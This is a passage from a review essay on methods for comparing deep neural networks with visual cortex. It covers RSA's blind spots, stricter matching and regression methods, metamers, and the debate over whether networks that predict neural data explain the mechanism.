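For any invertible matrix M, replacing W1 with M × W1 and W2 with W2 × M⁻¹ changes the hidden activity but leaves the output the same for every input, because the two changes cancel. Applying this to P, with (1, 1) and (1, −1) as the rows of M, gives Q. If M instead multiplies x1 by 10 and the next layer divides it by 10, the output is still unchanged, but vertical stripes now dominate the distances between images and the RSA score changes. RSA can therefore miss a difference in tuning, as with P and Q, and can give different scores to networks that compute the same function.

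Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, derived every setting of the weights with which such a network solves a task at minimum error. Most of these solutions leave the hidden activity almost unconstrained, and they demonstrated this with one in which the hidden activity for a set of items traces the outline of an elephant. But in the solutions with the smallest weights, the task and its data completely determine the distances between the items' hidden activity patterns. When they compared solutions of different kinds, regression scores depended more on the kind of solution than on whether the two networks computed the same function. RSA scores varied unpredictably whenever one of the networks had an unconstrained hidden layer.

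They also examined which pressures would push a network towards the constrained solutions. Resistance to noise in the weights does, but good performance on new data and resistance to noise in the input do not. This is a possible reason why networks and cortex might agree, if both have to work with imprecise connections, but a similarity score does not test this hypothesis about training and evolution. The proof covers only two-layer networks without rectification. In a rectified network trained on handwritten digits, the researchers could still reshape the hidden activity into a picture of two elephants without changing the predicted label of any training image.

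Conversely, with a suitable set of images, two systems can produce similar distances from different features. In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) added a small patch to each image from a macaque experiment, with the patch's position indicating the image's category. They placed the patches so that categories far apart in the monkeys' IT activity had patches far apart in the image. A network trained on these images relied entirely on the patch, and its accuracy dropped to about chance without it. Its RSA score with IT still equalled that of a network trained in the ordinary way. When the researchers removed the patches or arranged them differently, the score fell.

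The experimenters needed the monkeys' data to place the patches, so the coincidence is contrived. Dujmović and colleagues reply that real image sets contain milder versions of it. Dogs resemble cats and differ from ships in shape, colour and texture, so a system that uses only shape and one that uses only texture could place the same categories close together.

*Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) describes simulations that changed the roles of individual neurons in a population while RSA and CKA scores stayed matched. It also notes that the inventors of these measures never meant them to establish that two circuits are the same. *Representational geometry*, a 2013 review, presents it as an advantage that RSA does not require matching individual units to neurons. P and Q look identical for the same reason.

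### Stricter comparisons

A simple way to separate P from Q is to forbid weighted sums and pair each neuron with one unit. Over the four images, the neuron correlates perfectly with P's first unit but only at 0.71 with either unit of Q. One-to-one matching finds the pairing with the highest average correlation, but it requires as many units as neurons. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) extends it to populations of different sizes. A unit can split its weight among several neurons, but the total weight must be equal across units and equal across neurons.

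The equal totals prevent the common error of matching each neuron to its best unit without constraint, which makes a wide layer resemble almost everything. Khosla and Williams give an example of two small networks that have nothing in common but both match a larger one perfectly, because the larger one contains the tuning curves of both. They also applied a random rotation to the 64 first-layer filters of AlexNet, which is the change from P to Q on a real network. Soft matching detects this rotation, but RSA does not. Using soft matching, they found that the tuning of single units recurs across networks, and across brains, more often than chance predicts, even in deep layers. Training therefore does not distribute information across units as arbitrarily as the algebra would allow.

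One-to-one matching can be too strict, however. Brains of the same species differ in their number of neurons, and if one monkey's V2 neurons were related to another's as Q is to P, the method would reject the second monkey as a model of the first. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2025) proposes finding the strictest set of transformations that still maps one animal's responses onto another's as accurately as possible. A model then has to match the brain under those same transformations, in both directions.

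They first tried this on copies of an AlexNet trained from different starting weights, with a smooth form of rectification and added noise. A weighted sum mapped one copy onto another very well in every layer before rectification, but only moderately well afterward, because rectification loses information when it sets negative outputs to zero. They therefore undid the rectification, applied the weighted sum and rectified again. This predicted the other copy nearly as well as a large nonlinear network did, and it distinguished layers better than either plain regression or soft matching. An approximate version also beat plain regression in recordings from 31 mice, but not in human fMRI data, perhaps because a voxel averages over too many neurons.

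Thobani and colleagues conclude that accurate prediction does not conflict with identifying a mechanism. This appears to contradict Avitan and Golan because the two groups tested different abilities. Thobani and colleagues mainly measured whether a method can distinguish one layer or brain area from another, while Avitan and Golan measured whether it can identify which network produced the data. A method can therefore distinguish V1 from V4 and still confuse two models of V1.

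Regression from neurons to a network's units can reveal units that the recorded neurons do not account for, which the usual regression from units to neurons can miss. Suppose that P gains a third unit, which responds to colour, and that the recorded neurons ignore colour. The network still predicts the neurons perfectly, because the regression gives the new unit a weight of zero, but the neurons cannot predict the new unit. *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses* raises the same concern about models of hearing. In Thobani and colleagues' fMRI comparison of several networks with the higher ventral areas, regression from networks to voxels barely distinguished the networks, while regression from voxels to networks distinguished them clearly.

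When researchers predict network units from brain recordings (the reverse direction), a unit that depends on fine detail will be hard to predict from voxels, or from a hundred recorded neurons, even if V1 has many neurons like it. A low reverse score for an early layer may therefore reflect the recording method.

Another approach keeps the usual direction, predicting the brain from the model, but examines which parts of the brain's response the model predicts. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* does this with fMRI responses from V1 to V4 in eight people who had viewed the same 515 photographs. The researchers found patterns of activity across voxels that recurred reliably over repeated viewings, ranked them by reliability, and measured how much of the top ten a prediction recovered. Predictions from another person's brain recovered 96 per cent of the first pattern and 87 per cent of the first ten,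 weighted by reliability.

They compared trained networks with untrained networks of the same architecture and found 29 pairs with almost equal accuracy. In 23 of these pairs, the recovered patterns differed more than they usually do between two human brains that predict equally well, and in 21 the trained network recovered more. The networks in each pair would have looked about equal on accuracy alone. The method does not show what the missing patterns represent, and it cannot distinguish P from Q because they make identical predictions. Reverse regression cannot distinguish P from Q either if the recorded neurons fire as x1 and x2.

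### Images chosen to expose a difference

All these methods compare responses to a fixed set of images, which may not include the images on which a network and a brain disagree. Suppose a neuron's response is x1, the vertical contrast of an image, and a network S has a single unit that computes x1 + x2, where x2 is the horizontal contrast. If the two contrasts happen to be equal in every test image, half of S's output is exactly x1, and S predicts the neuron perfectly. Testing one image of vertical stripes and one of horizontal stripes, with equal contrast, would reveal the error, because S responds equally to both and the neuron does not.

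Such a pair is a metamer of S. For a real network, a researcher can make one by starting from noise and adjusting the pixels until a layer's activity matches its response to a photograph. If people cannot recognise the resulting image, the layer discards information that human vision keeps, even if it accurately predicts neural responses to ordinary photographs. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, cite evidence that people recognise metamers from adversarially trained networks more easily. Adversarial training also raises V1 and V2 scores on Brain-Score.

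The texture experiments in V2 use a related principle. A model that measures only energy at each orientation and scale effectively cannot tell a texture from its matched noise. A layer that also fails to separate them is a poor candidate for V2, even if it scores well on photographs.

Qian and colleagues also compared networks with brains by their errors. For each pair of object categories, they found the weighted sum of a population's activity that best separates the two and calculated it for every image. They then correlated these values between two populations. The correlation is low when both populations classify 90 per cent of images correctly but do worst on different images. For V4 and IT neurons in two macaques, the correlation was 0.57. Between macaques and 43 networks trained on ImageNet, it averaged 0.29, and it was lower for the more accurate networks (r = −0.70). Adversarial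 training did not raise it. The macaque benchmark is uncertain because it comes from two animals, with about 100 neurons from each, but the gap to the networks is large.

### Prediction and mechanistic explanation

The philosophers of science David Kaplan and Carl Craver offer a standard for the stronger claim. They hold that a model explains a phenomenon mechanistically if its variables correspond to parts, activities and properties of the real mechanism, and the dependencies among the variables correspond to causal relations among those parts. Q seems to fail this standard as a model of the neuron, because no unit in Q corresponds to the neuron.

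The philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins argue that deep networks can nonetheless meet the requirement. Every mechanistic model leaves out detail, so the correspondence has to hold only at the relevant level of detail. A model of V2 does not need ion channels to be right about how V2 combines its inputs. Brains of the same species differ in their individual neurons, so a model should not have to match any one brain more closely than another brain does. Thobani and colleagues, including Cao and Yamins, turned this into a measurement. Under their proposal, P and Q would count as the same model if differences like theirs are common between animals, and as different models otherwise.

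Cao and Yamins also explain why prediction might be evidence of more than correlation. A hard task has fewer solutions than an easy one, so if evolution and training both solved the same hard task under similar limits, their solutions are likely to have much in common. A network that predicts neurons' responses, but whose training used no neural data, therefore supports the idea that these shared constraints shaped the brain. The mathematical results of Braun and colleagues are consistent with this, since the smallest solutions to a task share their geometry even though the others do not.

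The evidence supports this argument better in IT than in V1 or V2, where networks that recognize objects more accurately do not predict neural responses better. Natural images must still constrain the early layers somewhat, because untrained networks lack the texture preference and surround suppression of trained ones.

Low scores may also be more informative than high ones. If a layer fails to predict a V2 neuron even with a flexible readout, enough images and units of the right size, then no weighted sum of that layer's units provides the information that drives the neuron. Regression can exclude many models this way, but a high score does not rule out any model that contains the information, including P and Q.

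*Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition* (2024) argues that RSA cannot identify which mechanism a network and a brain share. Different similarity measures pick out different correspondences, and the method itself cannot determine which of them matters for recognising objects.

In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2022), Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argued more broadly that the benchmarks compare networks with brains on images in which many properties vary together, so a good score does not show which property is responsible. Psychologists test a hypothesis by changing one property and holding the rest constant, and Bowers and colleagues argued that the networks mostly fail on experiments of that kind. *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic* continues this line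 of work and argues that networks can fail these experiments and still get high RSA scores, because such scores are easy to obtain between systems that classify objects in different ways.

Tal Golan and colleagues replied that deep networks are a language for stating hypotheses, so a network's failure in an experiment counts against that network and its built-in assumptions, not the whole approach. A group that included developers of Brain-Score also replied, defending shared benchmarks because a theory of vision has to produce predictions for any image and common tests let researchers compare rival theories. These replies are compatible with much of the criticism, because a benchmark can include controlled experiments.

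Researchers studying early visual cortex have already run many of the experiments that Bowers and colleagues call for, including the tests with textures and matched noise and with gratings in the surround. The networks passed some of these tests and failed others, which a single regression score would not have shown.

Serre and Pavlick (2025), in *From Prediction to Understanding*, suggest that a digital twin of V1 might produce output indistinguishable from real recordings and still misrepresent how V1 works. Ptolemy's epicycles predicted the planets well with a false account of their motion. More recently, networks trained on simulated Newtonian orbits predicted the orbits accurately but failed on related physics problems. Serre and Pavlick recommend taking digital twins apart to find the operations inside. They consider this worthwhile even where the brain turns out to work differently,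 because each mechanism becomes a hypothesis that physiologists can test.

### Whether brain data can explain a network

Researchers can also use knowledge of visual cortex to try to understand a network. If a layer resembles V2, does knowledge of V2 explain the layer? The answer depends on whether they want to describe a unit's tuning, predict its output for new images, or show what the rest of the network uses it for.

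Suppose that network Q's next layer subtracts the second unit from the first, which gives (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 2 × x2. The network's answer then depends only on horizontal stripes. Q's second unit prefers vertical stripes, and horizontal ones suppress it. The formula x1 − x2 predicts its output exactly. But neither the tuning nor the formula shows that the network's answer ignores vertical stripes. The two units together still predict the vertical-preferring neuron perfectly, through information that the network never uses. Subtracting x1 from both units would ruin that prediction but leave the answer unchanged.

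Brain data help most with describing a unit's tuning. Physiologists have supplied stimuli, measures and terms, including orientation tuning, modulation indices and surround suppression, that help researchers decide which properties of a unit to look for first. But a label taken from physiology can mislead, as it did for the AlexNet unit that fitted the curvature model but responded to lines at one orientation.

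Brain data add little to predictions of a unit's output, because anyone with the weights can calculate that output for any image. A verbal description such as "prefers naturalistic texture" is still useful if it predicts the unit's responses to new images, because it is much shorter than the weights, but testing it requires only the network.

A similarity score cannot show a unit's causal role. Testing whether AlexNet depends on its texture preference to recognise objects would require removing that preference from the second layer and comparing the loss of accuracy with the loss after removing something else of the same size. Judging by the deletion experiments that Barrett, Morcos and Macke reviewed, the strength of the preference would not be enough to predict the result. The circuit studies of InceptionV1 and the studies of compact V4 models used weights and ablations to investigate causal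 roles.

Even when physiologists understand a cortical area well, their explanation may not apply to a network that resembles it. Surround suppression in VGG16 resembles that in V1, but subtraction fits most of the network's layers better than the division used to explain suppression in V1. For V2 there is less of an explanation to apply, because the origin of its preference for texture is still disputed.
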